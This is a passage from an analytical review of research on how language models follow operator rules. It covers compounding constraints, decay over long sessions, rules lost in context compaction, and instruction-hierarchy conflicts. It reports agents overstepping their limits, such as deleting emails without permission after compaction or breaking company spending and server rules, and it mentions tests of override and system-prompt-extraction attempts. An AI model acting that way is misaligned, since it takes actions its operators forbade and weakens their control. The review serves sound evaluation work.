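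Averaged over the models, adherence to each rule still fell, from 71% with one rule to 41% with eight. Each extra rule cut it to about 92% of its previous level. Breaking one rule barely predicted whether a model would break another. The average correlation between pairs of rules was 0.07, and the highest correlations were between rules that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. It is therefore roughly correct to treat failures as independent in the compounding calculation, but wrong to treat the adherence rate as constant.

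GPT-5.5 did best, but once there were seven rules, it obeyed all of them in fewer than half of its answers. In Arize's test, the same model included thousands of required words. A limit of "200 rules" or "2,000 rules" is therefore not informative without a description of the rules. In Vasileva's test, models kept following rules that need a single decision, such as including a given word, much more reliably than rules that need tracking throughout the answer, such as a word count. A refund limit seems closer to a single-decision rule.

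Even after contradictory rules are removed, the remaining rules can affect one another. Kutomanov gives the example of a rule that limits lines of code to 79 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro obeyed it 97% and 99% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% and 20% of the time alongside five other style rules. One of the style rules in *When Instructions Multiply* requires a licence notice, which adds more lines that the model must keep short. The model may break the length rule more often because it has more lines to get wrong, rather than because it is worse at counting characters.

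### Rules that cannot interfere

Kutomanov designed an experiment to remove this problem. A model receives a meaningless string of common nouns and a list of replacements, such as "lake" to "stone", and has to copy the string, making those replacements. Each rule applies to a different word, so following one doesn't make another harder to follow. Kutomanov recorded 642,430 replacements by GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. He estimated the separate effects of the length of the text, the position of the word in the answer, the share of words to replace, the number of rules and each rule's place in the list.

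With the other four held constant, each doubling of the number of rules multiplied the odds of a correct replacement by about 0.65. If a model follows each of 10 rules 98% of the time, its odds of following any one rule are 49 to 1. Going to 80 rules is three doublings, which would lower those odds to about 13.5 to 1, or 93%. Compounded over 80 rules, that gives about a 0.3% chance of obeying all of them, compared with 20% if the rate per rule had stayed at 98%.

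Kutomanov's main result is an "instruction capacity" of about 37 rules at 95% accuracy, or about 18 when the model has to replace every word. To calculate it, he adds up the losses of all the rules in the list and compares the total with a threshold, so the capacity isn't the point at which the model starts getting 5% of its replacements wrong. By his fitted curves, a single replacement under the 37th rule, near the start of a short text with few replacements, would still almost certainly be correct. His method could be used to compare models on one scale, but an operator can't use the figure to decide how many rules to write.

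The experiment also shows how an effect of text length can be mistaken for an effect of the number of rules. In about a third of the requests, GPT-4o mini lost its place and skipped lines or stopped early. Tasks with more rules also had longer texts, and the model lost its place more often in them, including in all nine tasks with 256 rules. Among tasks with the same length and the same share of replaced words, the number of rules made no systematic difference to how often this happened.

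### Rules that do not apply

Every rule in these experiments applied to the answer. The more specific prediction from Duncan's work on goal neglect is that rules do harm even when they don't apply. A system prompt contains many such rules, because most conversations involve only a few of the situations it covers.

*RuleArena* (2024) comes close to testing this. Its models calculated taxes using rules in the prompt. The researchers added tax forms containing only zeros to one version, so the rules for those forms didn't affect the result. They added the same amount of meaningless text to another. The irrelevant rules lowered accuracy significantly, while the meaningless text lowered it only slightly, so length can't explain the difference. The irrelevant rules were also about tax and would have been easy to confuse with the relevant ones. In people, too, extra rules did harm only when they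 belonged to the same part of the task.

But calculating a tax bill incorrectly is different from breaking a standing rule. The model also has to work out that a form full of zeros changes nothing, which adds to the task.

*KCIF* (2024) tested conditional instructions, including some that didn't apply. For example, a model might be told to add one to its answer if the answer was a number, when the answer was a word. Such an instruction should have had no effect, yet instructions of this kind lowered performance by 5–20%. Instructions to reverse a text or change its case lowered it by 35%, even in the strongest models tested. A model could lose points by carrying out an instruction that didn't apply, which is the opposite of neglect. An agent would make the same mistake if it asked for approval on a $40 refund when its instructions required approval only for larger ones.

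Both studies used models from 2024, and neither scored what Duncan's group scored in people, which is whether the rules that do apply suffer.

### Prompts from real agents

*AGENTIF* (2025) takes its instructions from real agent applications. They average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, some of which apply only under certain conditions. According to Kutomanov, even the best model fully obeyed fewer than 30% of the instructions. But even a model that obeyed each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, would fully obey only about 29% of instructions (0.9¹¹·⁹).

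*AGENTIF* also found that models rarely follow very long instructions perfectly, and recommends splitting the work into smaller tasks with shorter instructions. The longer prompts contained more text as well as more constraints, and the study didn't vary the two separately, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of the number of rules.

Later models do better on similar material, though on a different test. Kutomanov's review describes AdvancedIF, a set of 1,645 expert-written conversations, some of which test system-prompt requirements. Each conversation has up to 20 criteria, and GPT-5 met all of them in 77.9% of conversations. However, another model judged those answers, and model judges can be too lenient. In *When Instructions Multiply*, a judge model passed 65.7% of answers to prompts with ten rules, while a program that checked the same rules passed 21.3%.

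## Experiments with longer contexts and summarised histories

In most of the experiments on second tasks and rule counts, the model gave a single answer, so the rules were only a few hundred words from where they applied. An agent may go through dozens of exchanges, after which a rule may be far back in the context, or a summary may have replaced the part of the history that contained it.

Longer jobs seem to produce more failures of this kind. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 records of agents using websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and had a language model classify what went wrong. As jobs required more steps, planning errors and memory failures, such as losing track of a constraint, came to dominate. But the longer jobs were also more complicated, and the study didn't measure how well agents followed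 any particular rule.

### Twenty-five turns of debugging

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) varied the session length but kept the final request the same. In 4,416 trials, 12 models helped a software team find out why a web application had lost contact with its cache. In the second turn (a turn is one user message and the model's response), the user told the model to read a policy file containing eight rules. After a few specific requests, the user just told it to keep investigating. On turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against each rule.

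Three rules required a phrase and five prohibited something. Gamage has results for each rule from only four of the models. One of these, Gemma 4 31B, broke only one rule, twice in 363 trials. This table shows how adherence in the other three changed between turn 5 and turn 25, in per cent:

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 |
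| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 |
| End with "[AUDIT-OK]" | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| No headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |
| No "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 |

Gamage's main example is Mistral Large 3, which followed the rule against bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. Over the same turns, every report began with "STATUS:" and included the incident number, and at least 93% had the required ending. Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less often as the context grows but keep following requirements.

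The table doesn't support such a general conclusion. Nearly all the decline comes from the rule against bullet points and, in Mistral, the rule against code blocks. Adherence to the other three prohibitions was at least 87% at every session length. At turn 25, Qwen's average adherence was 79% for the prohibitions and 78% for the requirements. Nemotron included the required phrases much more often as sessions got longer.

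Gamage argues that difficulty can't explain the contrast, because the rules about bullet points and the incident number are both labelled hard. But those labels are Gamage's own and don't come from testing each rule separately. The ban on the first person is also labelled hard, and models almost always obeyed it.

The other eight models have only a combined score, the share of reports that broke at least one rule. This share varied widely, rising from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 for Llama 3.3 70B but falling from 10% to 3% for GPT-4.1.

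The experiment also differs from an operator's situation in two ways. First, all eight rules concern format or wording. Gamage argues that a ban on bullet points has the same structure as a ban on revealing the names of internal servers, but acknowledges that this experiment can't show whether compliance with the two decays at the same rate. Second, the abstract describes the rules as system-prompt instructions, but they arrived as a tool result, and the system prompt contained only the assistant's role and its task. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a tool result has no authority of its own, although here the user had asked the model to acknowledge the rules. The closest equivalent for an operator is a refund limit in a policy document that the agent opens as it works.

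### Adding tools that the agent doesn't need

In one arm of Gamage's experiment, the model had only the three tools it needed. In another, it also had the definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools, for jobs such as setting up a database. These definitions increased the average context at turn 5 from about 2,600 tokens to about 12,600.

If the extra tools lower adherence, the cause could be their length or their content, which is easy to confuse with the debugging work. To separate the two, a third arm replaced the cloud tools with 20 neutral definitions that had the same structure but described only monitoring probes. The neutral definitions should lower adherence as much as the cloud tools if length is the cause, and less if content is.

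Gamage reports that content accounts for 62% of the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and all of it in Llama 3.3 70B. The neutral definitions were somewhat longer than the cloud tools, so the comparison doesn't understate the effect of length. But both models' effects are small. Averaged over all session lengths, Gemini broke at least one rule in 46% of reports with the cloud tools and 33% without them, and Llama did so in 27% and 19%. With about 180 trials per arm, chance could explain both Llama's whole difference and the 8 points that Gamage attributes to content in Gemini.

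The third arm also covered only those two models, and neither belongs to the group in which Gamage found the contrast between prohibitions and requirements. It therefore can't show why Mistral, Qwen or Nemotron started using bullet points. The other two arms offer some evidence about that. This table shows adherence to the rule against bullet points, in per cent:

| Turn | Mistral, no added tools | Mistral, cloud tools | Qwen, no added tools | Qwen, cloud tools |
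|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 10 | 53 | 53 | 37 | 7 |
| 13 | 37 | 37 | 30 | 13 |
| 16 | 33 | 43 | 27 | 7 |
| 20 | 27 | 33 | 20 | 3 |
| 25 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 7 |

The cloud tools lowered Qwen's adherence at turn 5 as much as running the session for 20 more turns did. In Mistral, the tools made no clear difference after turn 5. From turn 10 onwards, Mistral's adherence averaged 37% with the tools and 34% without them, and it fell from 53% to 20% in both arms as the sessions grew longer.

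Mistral's results are hard to reconcile with Gamage's preferred explanation, which is that a growing context dilutes the attention the rule receives. Gamage supports it with a regression in which the number of tokens predicts failures and the number of turns doesn't, but it pools data from many models. If the number of tokens had caused Mistral's decline, another 10,000 should have made it worse, since even the longest sessions reached only about 35,000. Something that builds up from turn to turn fits the results better. It could be the model's own earlier answers or the amount of text between the rule and the report, which tool definitions may not increase because some platforms, including Anthropic's, put them before the conversation.

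### Do prohibitions fail sooner than requirements?

Mittal seems to have found the opposite, since the model mostly obeyed prohibitions when given a second task but often failed to produce required endings. Mittal explained this by saying that a prohibition is relevant to every token, so the model has constant opportunities to apply it. Gamage argues from the same fact that the model has to suppress its usual behaviour at every step, and so has constant opportunities to fail. Because the fact has been used to support opposite conclusions, it can't explain either result on its own.

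The two sets of results agree wherever the rules are similar. Banned words stayed out of the answers in both studies. Exact endings were among the most fragile rules in Mittal's study, and "[AUDIT-OK]" was the least reliable of the required phrases for Qwen and, at most session lengths, for Nemotron. The results differ only on bullet points and code blocks, which Mittal didn't ban. Mittal's nearest equivalent, a rule that set the number of bullet points, was also one of the worst affected.

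One possible reason is habit. Language models commonly use bullet points in technical reports and put log extracts in code blocks, but they can easily write a report without "however". Neither study measured how often the models used any of these when no rule forbade them, so the strength of each habit is a guess. Habit also can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary prose is full of commas, yet two of Mittal's three models avoided them as reliably with the arithmetic problem as without it. And a habit doesn't grow stronger between turn 5 and turn 25, so something else must weaken the rule's effect.

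Longer answers may also lower adherence, because a single bullet point anywhere in the report breaks the rule. The final request was the same in every session, but after 25 turns the model may have had more to report. If every line had the same chance of beginning with a bullet point, the reports would have to become about 3.5 times as long for length alone to lower adherence from 73% to 33%, since 0.73³·⁵ is about 0.33. Gamage didn't adjust for length, though the published trial data would allow it. In Mittal's experiment, adding one arithmetic problem to the prompt made the answers only about 16% longer, so the model had few extra chances to break a prohibition.

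Models may also copy their earlier answers, and by turn 25 the context contains more than 20 of them. Every answer that starts with "STATUS:" is an example for the next one. An answer without bullet points is a much less obvious example of the rule against them, while a single violation puts a bulleted list in the context. This couldn't happen in Mittal's experiment, where each session had only one answer. Copying would explain why Mistral got worse with more turns but not with more tools, and why Nemotron's required phrases became more reliable over time, which dilution can't explain.

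Gamage accepts that copying from earlier answers may exaggerate the decline but doubts that it explains everything, because copying should have made the required phrases appear reliably from turn 5, and Nemotron's did not. This objection is fairly weak, because a model that often leaves a phrase out of its first answers has little to copy in later ones.

These data rule out the idea that prohibitions in general fail sooner than requirements, but they can't separate the effects of habit, answer length and copying. To test for copying, Gamage suggests replacing the model's earlier answers with ones that follow every rule. If Mistral then avoided bullet points at turn 25, copying its earlier slips would be the cause, but if it still used them, the distance from the rule would be a better explanation.

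Habit and answer length seem less likely to make an agent break a refund limit, because issuing a large refund isn't a stylistic habit and a longer reply doesn't contain more refunds. In a long session, the agent could still copy an earlier unapproved refund, because that refund would remain in the context as an example.

### Fifty turns of conversation

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested more varied rules in longer conversations. They extracted 1,446 rules from real chats with language models, such as "Include rhymes" and "Don't use any pronouns". They left out rules that models tend to follow anyway and rules that judges often disagreed on. Simulated users then held 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each with 11 models, asking questions that might come up during a day. The users gave the rules in their messages, and each rule applied to every later answer until the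 user cancelled it.

Another model judged whether the answers followed the rule. It was right about 94% of the time on a set of test answers, and most of its mistakes were rejecting answers that did follow the rule. The scores are therefore probably a little too low, but these mistakes shouldn't make the scores decline over time unless later answers are harder to judge.

With a single rule given in the first turn, average adherence fell by 26 points between turn 1 and turn 50. The drop ranged from 4.5 points for GLM-4.7-Flash to 54.5 for Gemma3-4B. When the user gave three rules at once, the share of answers that followed all three fell by 38 points.

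The largest drop, about 65 points, came when users started with one rule and added another every ten turns until there were three. Much of that drop occurred because an answer at turn 50 had to satisfy three rules and an answer at turn 1 only one. A fairer comparison is with conversations that had three rules from the start. After the third rule arrived, the conversations that received their rules one at a time did worse than these, even though two of their rules were more recent. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier rules or combining them with the new ones. The result also fits the presentation hypothesis, since the rules were scattered over three messages.

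This evidence suggests that adherence to requirements declines too. Most of the example rules in the paper require something, like a Shakespearean style or a poetic ending. A model that follows such a rule for ten turns has ten examples of it in the context, yet average adherence fell. Canaverde and colleagues don't report prohibitions and requirements separately, so their study can't show whether adherence declines faster for one than for the other.

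In another set of conversations, the user cancelled the rule every ten turns and gave a new one. Each time, average adherence returned to roughly its first-turn level, even at turn 41, when the context was far longer. A long context therefore doesn't in itself stop a model from following a rule. Adherence seems to depend on how much has happened since the user gave the rule. After each new rule, adherence fell faster than it had after the first turn, perhaps because the context was full of answers written under cancelled rules, though no one has tested this.

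Some models may have declined partly because the rule was deleted from their context. When a conversation outgrew the context window, the software dropped the oldest messages, including the one that contained the rule. Most of the models had windows between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. GPT-oss-120B wrote so much that its single-rule conversations averaged 95,000 tokens, not counting its reasoning, and their lengths varied widely. Its drop of 35.5 points may therefore include conversations in which the rule had been deleted.

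Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gives clearer evidence that adherence can decline even when the rule is still in the context. Its context window holds more than a million tokens, and its single-rule conversations averaged 34,000. Its adherence still fell by 10.5 points with one rule and by 24 points with three.

The questions didn't get systematically harder as the conversations went on, so the decline isn't evidence for the shared-capacity hypothesis. It shows that adherence can fall during an undemanding conversation, so an experiment with a demanding one has to subtract that effect. Neither Gamage nor Canaverde and colleagues asked the models to restate the rules, so their results can't distinguish failed recall from the pattern in TriggerBench, where GPT-4o could answer direct questions about a constraint but failed to act on it.

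### When a summary replaces the history

Compaction shortens the context, but it can make adherence much worse. In Chen's test of 1,323 episodes, each ending in a forbidden request, one round of compaction raised the share of episodes with a breach from 0% to 30%. The seven models differed widely. After compaction, the rate was 0% for GLM-5.1, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

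The agent followed the rule more reliably when the summary still contained it. Chen had three other models check the summaries from 81 episodes for the rule and took a majority vote. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 episodes where it had survived, but broke it 40% of the time in the other 63. One of the three models classified every summary as having lost the rule, so a summary counted as keeping it only if both of the others classified it that way.

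In a test with GLM-5.1, Chen edited the summaries directly, because a summary that omits the rule might also be worse in other ways. When the rule was removed from a summary, the agent broke it in 60% of episodes, compared with none when the rule was restored to the same summary.

These failures happen because compaction deletes the rule, not because load makes the agent neglect it. The agent broke no rules before compaction, when it had more text to handle and the forbidden request was the same. Agents that had never received a rule did the forbidden thing in 47% of episodes, and agents whose summaries had lost the rule behaved much the same.

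A summary that omits the rule may sometimes make a violation more likely than if the agent had never had the rule. DeepSeek did the forbidden thing in 59% of episodes after compaction, compared with 37% when it had never had a rule. Chen suggests that the summary made the request look like a normal part of the job. But each percentage comes from only 27 episodes, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

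Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the model never deleted anything before its context was compacted into a summary at 100,000 tokens. Afterwards, the user only told it to continue, and it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of these, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

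When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the missing instruction can't be the only cause. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. Even if the user then repeats the original instruction, it conflicts with the task in the summary.

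### What makes a summary lose a rule

Chen also had three models act on one another's summaries, with 15 episodes for each pairing. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule, in per cent:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

The failures depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it, though Chen attributes them to the writer alone. GLM's summaries led to few breaches whichever model acted on them, while GLM broke the rule in about half of the episodes when it worked from another model's summary. The agent also mattered. When both worked from DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude. A cautious agent may still decline a request for other reasons when the summary omits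 the rule.

Shorter summaries are more likely to omit a rule. When Chen cut the maximum length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and breaches rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased breaches, and after four rounds agents broke the rule in 78% of episodes.

Rules also disappear gradually in long coding jobs. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tracked three rules against cheating in jobs where an agent had to rebuild an existing program. On average, the first summary had lost about one of the three rules and the tenth had lost about two, even though the instructions for writing summaries explicitly called for constraints. Each summary builds on the last, so a lost rule is not restored. The models again differed a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out an average of 0.5 of the three rules, while GPT-5.3-Codex's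 left out 2.7.

The length of a history also affects whether its summary keeps the user's instructions. Wang and colleagues found that, in one set of agent histories, about 90% of users' standing instructions survived compaction at 10,000 tokens, but far fewer did at 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length. A long session can therefore weaken a rule both by separating it from the place where it applies and by making the summary less likely to include it.

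It is uncertain how often summaries lose instructions in practice. In Wang and colleagues' controlled tests, only 17% of instructions survived on average, but many of the histories were artificial. In one set, each history combined about 128 separate conversations, so a summary writer could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as expired, even though the instruction was worded to apply for the rest of the session. Wang and colleagues also tested instructions that were already part of real coding tasks, and no method preserved more than 29% of them. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, by contrast, 81% of constraints survived in a sample of 44 real coding sessions. The two studies used different models and software to write the summaries, so an operator can't assume that either study's results apply to its own agent.

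As Chen's smaller test with three models showed, a rule is safest in a system message that the software preserves. The full results, for five company rules, also cover tool results and stored memory:

| Where the agent received the rule | Rise in breaches after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message that the software preserves | 0 points |
| Tool result | 33 points |
| Stored memory | 45 points |
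| User's standing instruction | 50 points |

The system message is safer during compaction because the software copies it in full and summarises everything else. This doesn't show that models give it more weight. Gamage's policy file arrived as a tool result, so parts of it could be lost in a session long enough to need compaction.

### Company rules and trained norms

Five of Chen's nine rules were arbitrary company policies, such as writing emails only in English, using only one region's servers or spending no more than $100. The other four were safety norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. After compaction, breaches rose by 50 points for the company policies and by 6 points for the safety norms.

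This result doesn't support the familiarity hypothesis, which is about load, because Chen removed the rules instead of adding load. While the rules were visible, the models never broke either type, so the experiment gives no evidence that one type withstands a demanding task better than the other. It does show that training can lead models to follow some rules even after those rules are removed. A model that has learned not to disclose social security numbers can refuse without being told to, but it would not have learned from training which region's servers a company uses.

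The backup is only partial, even for safety norms. Breaches rose by 14 points for the rule against deleting production data and by 10 points for the rule against reading a secret login key, but did not rise for the rules about social security numbers and audit logs. To test the familiarity hypothesis itself, an experimenter would have to keep both types of rule in the context and make the task demanding enough that models start to break them.

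Training could also work against an operator's rule. If Mistral and Qwen went back to bullet points partly out of habit, they probably acquired that habit in training, and it conflicted with the rule in every answer. A refund limit doesn't conflict with any obvious habit, but the model didn't learn the limit in training either, so once it is gone from the context, the model has no way of knowing that $140 is too much.

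## Experiments on conflicting instructions

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context because it follows a contrary instruction, such as the billing manual's order to return every overcharge in full. Hierarchy tests deliberately give an agent two incompatible instructions and record which one it follows.

An agent's failure to follow its system prompt over a conflicting instruction is not in itself evidence of displacement, because a model may rank the two instructions wrongly even when the task is easy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent follows the operator's limit over the manual in 60% of conversations where it is given the refund amount, and in 45% of those where it has to calculate the amount. Only the 15-point difference could come from the harder task. The 40% failure rate in the easy version needs another explanation. Hierarchy benchmarks usually report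 one such rate, not the difference between two.

### From two levels to twelve

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models 100 writing tasks with pairs of contradictory rules that a program could check. In one test, the system message required at least ten sentences and the user asked for a blog post about Japan in fewer than five. The models obeyed a single rule 75% to 91% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When two rules conflicted, they satisfied the system message's rule and not the user's in only 10% to 46% of replies, depending on the model.

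*IHEval* (2025) added conflicts that involve conversation history and tool results, with 3,538 examples across nine tasks. The best open model resolved 48% of the conflicts correctly, according to a summary by Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava in *Position, Role or Label?* (2026).

Newer models do much better on IH-Benchmark, though its rules and scoring are different. McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user 85% of the time, and the user over instructions in tool results 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 98% and 97% on the two kinds of conflict, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% and 100%, and Qwen3-235B scored 60% and 5%. In 365 tests without a conflict, the models averaged 97% and 98%, so most of the failures come from the conflict and not from an inability to do what the rule requires.

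When users contradicted the system prompt, models obeyed limits on what they could enter in a tool request 92% of the time, but obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53% of the time. The refund limit is a rule of the first type. Average adherence rose from 78% to 93% when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicts among more than two levels of instructions. Its benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks in which numbered tags rank the instructions within a single message, with up to 12 levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of ten models, passing 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.5%. Zhang and colleagues contrast these results with OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which gives scores above 99% on two-level tests such as attempts to extract the system prompt.

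The contrast makes having many levels look harder than it is. To pass a coding task, a model had to write working code that satisfied every winning style rule, and there were six of these on average. GPT-5.4 satisfied all the winning style rules in 67.9% of the coding tasks. If it broke each rule independently of the others, it obeyed about 94% of them, since 0.94⁶ is about 0.69.

Three versions of the coding tasks, all with the same number of winning rules, give a more informative result. The first had six levels and no conflicts, the second had eight levels and four conflicts, and the third had 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points from the first version to the third in the six models tested. Overruled instructions are a little like rules that don't apply, so the drop gives some support to the rule-count hypothesis. But it may also come from the longer prompts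 or the extra work of figuring out which instructions were overruled.

### Separating position from authority

In most of these tests, the system prompt differs from the user's message in several ways at once. It comes first, has the system role, and may read like a policy. If the model follows the user's message instead, any of these differences could be the reason.

Laddha and colleagues built a benchmark called WhoWins to separate them. In a typical scenario, the model must produce structured data, and up to five sources each specify a different capitalization style for the field names. The sources are an operator's policy, a configuration file (in the same system message as the policy), the user, a tool result and a note saved from an earlier session. Other scenarios concern which tool to call, where to save a file, the order of three steps, or whether to carry out a restricted action.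 The wording of each instruction stays the same while its position, role or label changes. Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models from three families, running the Qwen models both with and without thinking, and scored 1,887,356 replies by program.

Models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when the same instructions came in separate messages. A benchmark that puts both instructions in one prompt may therefore misrepresent how an agent behaves when an operator's instruction conflicts with one from a tool.

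Across separate messages, the three families behaved differently. The ranges in this table run from the lowest to the highest result in each family. The first two rows are percentages of the replies that followed one of the competing instructions, and the third is a percentage of all usable replies:

| | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later instruction wins, with no operator involved | 69–89 | 60–81 | 51–58 |
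| Operator's instruction, sent first, beats a later one | 6–17 | 12–42 | 63–76 |
| The same, counting replies that followed neither as losses | 5–14 | 9–35 | 35–51 |

Qwen 3 mostly followed whichever instruction came last. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system and developer messages above the user's, mostly followed the operator when they acted. They took no action in 18% to 23% of their replies across the main experiments, usually because they asked for missing content. If those replies count as failures to follow the operator, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator's instruction about half the time and gpt-oss-20b about a third of the time.

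The system role was not always an advantage. Laddha and colleagues placed the operator's instruction first, either in the system message or in a user message, with the same text and label. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the instruction won less often from the system message in every model, by 6 to 49 points. However, the software also puts tool definitions in the system or developer message, so the instruction was beside them when it was in the system message and after them when it was in a user message. In format tasks, which had no such tools, the system role did no clear harm in any model, and in gpt-oss the operator's instruction won 11 to 14 points more often with it.

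The models followed the operator's message more often when it was sent last, wherever the software allowed that. The increase was 20 to 48 percentage points in Qwen 3 and 12 to 20 points in gpt-oss. The gpt-oss models followed a late developer message about 88% of the time, but followed the same text in a late user message 54% to 63% of the time, so they respond to a message's role as well as its position.

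Qwen 3's preference for the later of two conflicting instructions was 17 to 29 points weaker when both came before the task than when the later one came after it, so recency alone doesn't explain the preference. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the model may treat an instruction after the task as a correction, which is how people often use such instructions.

These effects of position appeared in prompts only a few lines long. They show that a system prompt's position can lead a model to follow a conflicting instruction instead, but under the position hypothesis, position should also matter more when the task is demanding.

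### The effect of thinking

Thinking helped the Qwen models most when the prompt stated how the instructions ranked. In one experiment, each instruction had a priority number and the system message explained that the lower number wins. Thinking raised the share of correct choices from 76% to 95% in Qwen3.5-122B, and nine of the 12 Qwen models improved. ManyIH-Bench also states the ranking, and GPT-5.4's score on its coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at high effort. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 27.9% with no reasoning to 18.7% at low effort, then rose to 51.3% at high effort. With reasoning switched off, it had worked through the conflicts in its visible answer.

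When the prompt didn't state a ranking, thinking raised the operator's share by 5 to 13 points in four of the five Qwen 3 models, but lowered it by 3 to 13 points in five of the seven Qwen 3.5 models. Only two of those declines held up in both halves of the scenarios. The runs with thinking also used different sampling settings, which may account for part of the change. A model can reason from a ranking stated in its prompt, but if none is stated, it must already have learned one.

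No model mentioned a contradiction or hedged in more than 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions. An operator who reads an agent's replies would therefore seldom learn that it had dropped a rule.

### The same conflicts in realistic prompts

One WhoWins experiment bears on whether surrounding text makes a model neglect an instruction. Laddha and colleagues took 50 scenarios about tools and files and sent each in two versions. In the bare version, each source's message contained only a label and an instruction. In the realistic version, the operator's instruction was one sentence in the middle of a system prompt of about 200 words, and the competing instruction appeared in an ordinary user message, a company document or a page of saved notes.

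The operator's instruction always came first in its conflicts. The last column of this table comes from separate conflicts that didn't involve the operator, and gives the change in how often the later instruction won:

| Model | Thinking | Operator wins, bare (%) | Operator wins, realistic (%) | Change in later instruction's wins (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Always on | 76 | 46 | +12 |
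| gpt-oss-120b | Always on | 85 | 70 | +10 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Off | 47 | 15 | +25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | On | 30 | 34 | +1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Off | 31 | 15 | +18 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | On | 20 | 34 | −8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | On | 10 | 27 | −7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Off | 4 | 20 | +4 |

With the realistic text, both gpt-oss models and several Qwen 3.5 models followed the operator's instructions clearly less often than in the bare version. Some models that had almost always ignored the operator in the bare version followed its instructions more often.

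Longer prompts might simply make a model's choice more random. The model would then follow each instruction closer to half the time, so the operator's share would fall if it had been high and rise if it had been low. That could explain the results for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-0.6B, but not for Qwen3.5-122B without thinking, where the operator's share started near half and fell to 15%.

The position hypothesis fits that model better. The model's preference for the later instruction grew by 25 points even when the operator wasn't involved, and this shift puts the operator at a disadvantage because its instructions always come first. If the two changes can be compared directly, position accounts for about 25 of the 32 points that the operator lost. By the same rough estimate, it accounts for 10 of the 15 points in gpt-oss-120b and 12 of the 30 in gpt-oss-20b. The rest would have to come from something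 about the operator's prompt.

But the effect is not general. Across all the models, with and without thinking, the preference for the later instruction rose clearly in ten cases and fell clearly in six. In the three largest Qwen 3.5 models, the realistic text cut the operator's share by 16 to 34 points with thinking off but did not lower it with thinking on. Thinking may help a model find or weigh an instruction that it would otherwise overlook. However, it did not prevent the drop in gpt-oss, which always reasons, or in Qwen3.5-2B, where the operator's share fell by 25 points with thinking on.

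Laddha and colleagues suggest that the operator's instruction may also lose because it no longer stands alone at the top of the system message. The competing instructions were surrounded by other text too, but sometimes by less of it. The guide for writing these texts called for 180 to 400 words around the operator's instruction and only 40 to 140 around the user's. This explanation falls under the presentation hypothesis, and it would worry anyone who runs a real agent, because the agent instructions in *AGENTIF* are on average several times as long as the operator texts here.

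The added text can also change which instruction it makes sense to follow. In one scenario, an assistant has to search the medical literature "using the method the systematic review protocol specifies". The operator's prompt names one search tool, and a document titled as the company's review procedures names another. The bare version presents these only as two contradictory lines, but in the realistic version a careful employee might well decide that the document is closer to the protocol and follow it.

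Several of these things probably happened at once. The experiment supports the position hypothesis in a few models, and it shows that how reliably a model follows the operator in a three-line test can be a poor predictor of how reliably it does so in a full prompt. It doesn't show that a demanding task displaces the rule, because the task was the same in both versions. To test whether burying the rule caused the change, an experimenter could keep the 200 words and move the operator's sentence to the top. If the operator's share recovered, the cause would be the rule's position within its own message.

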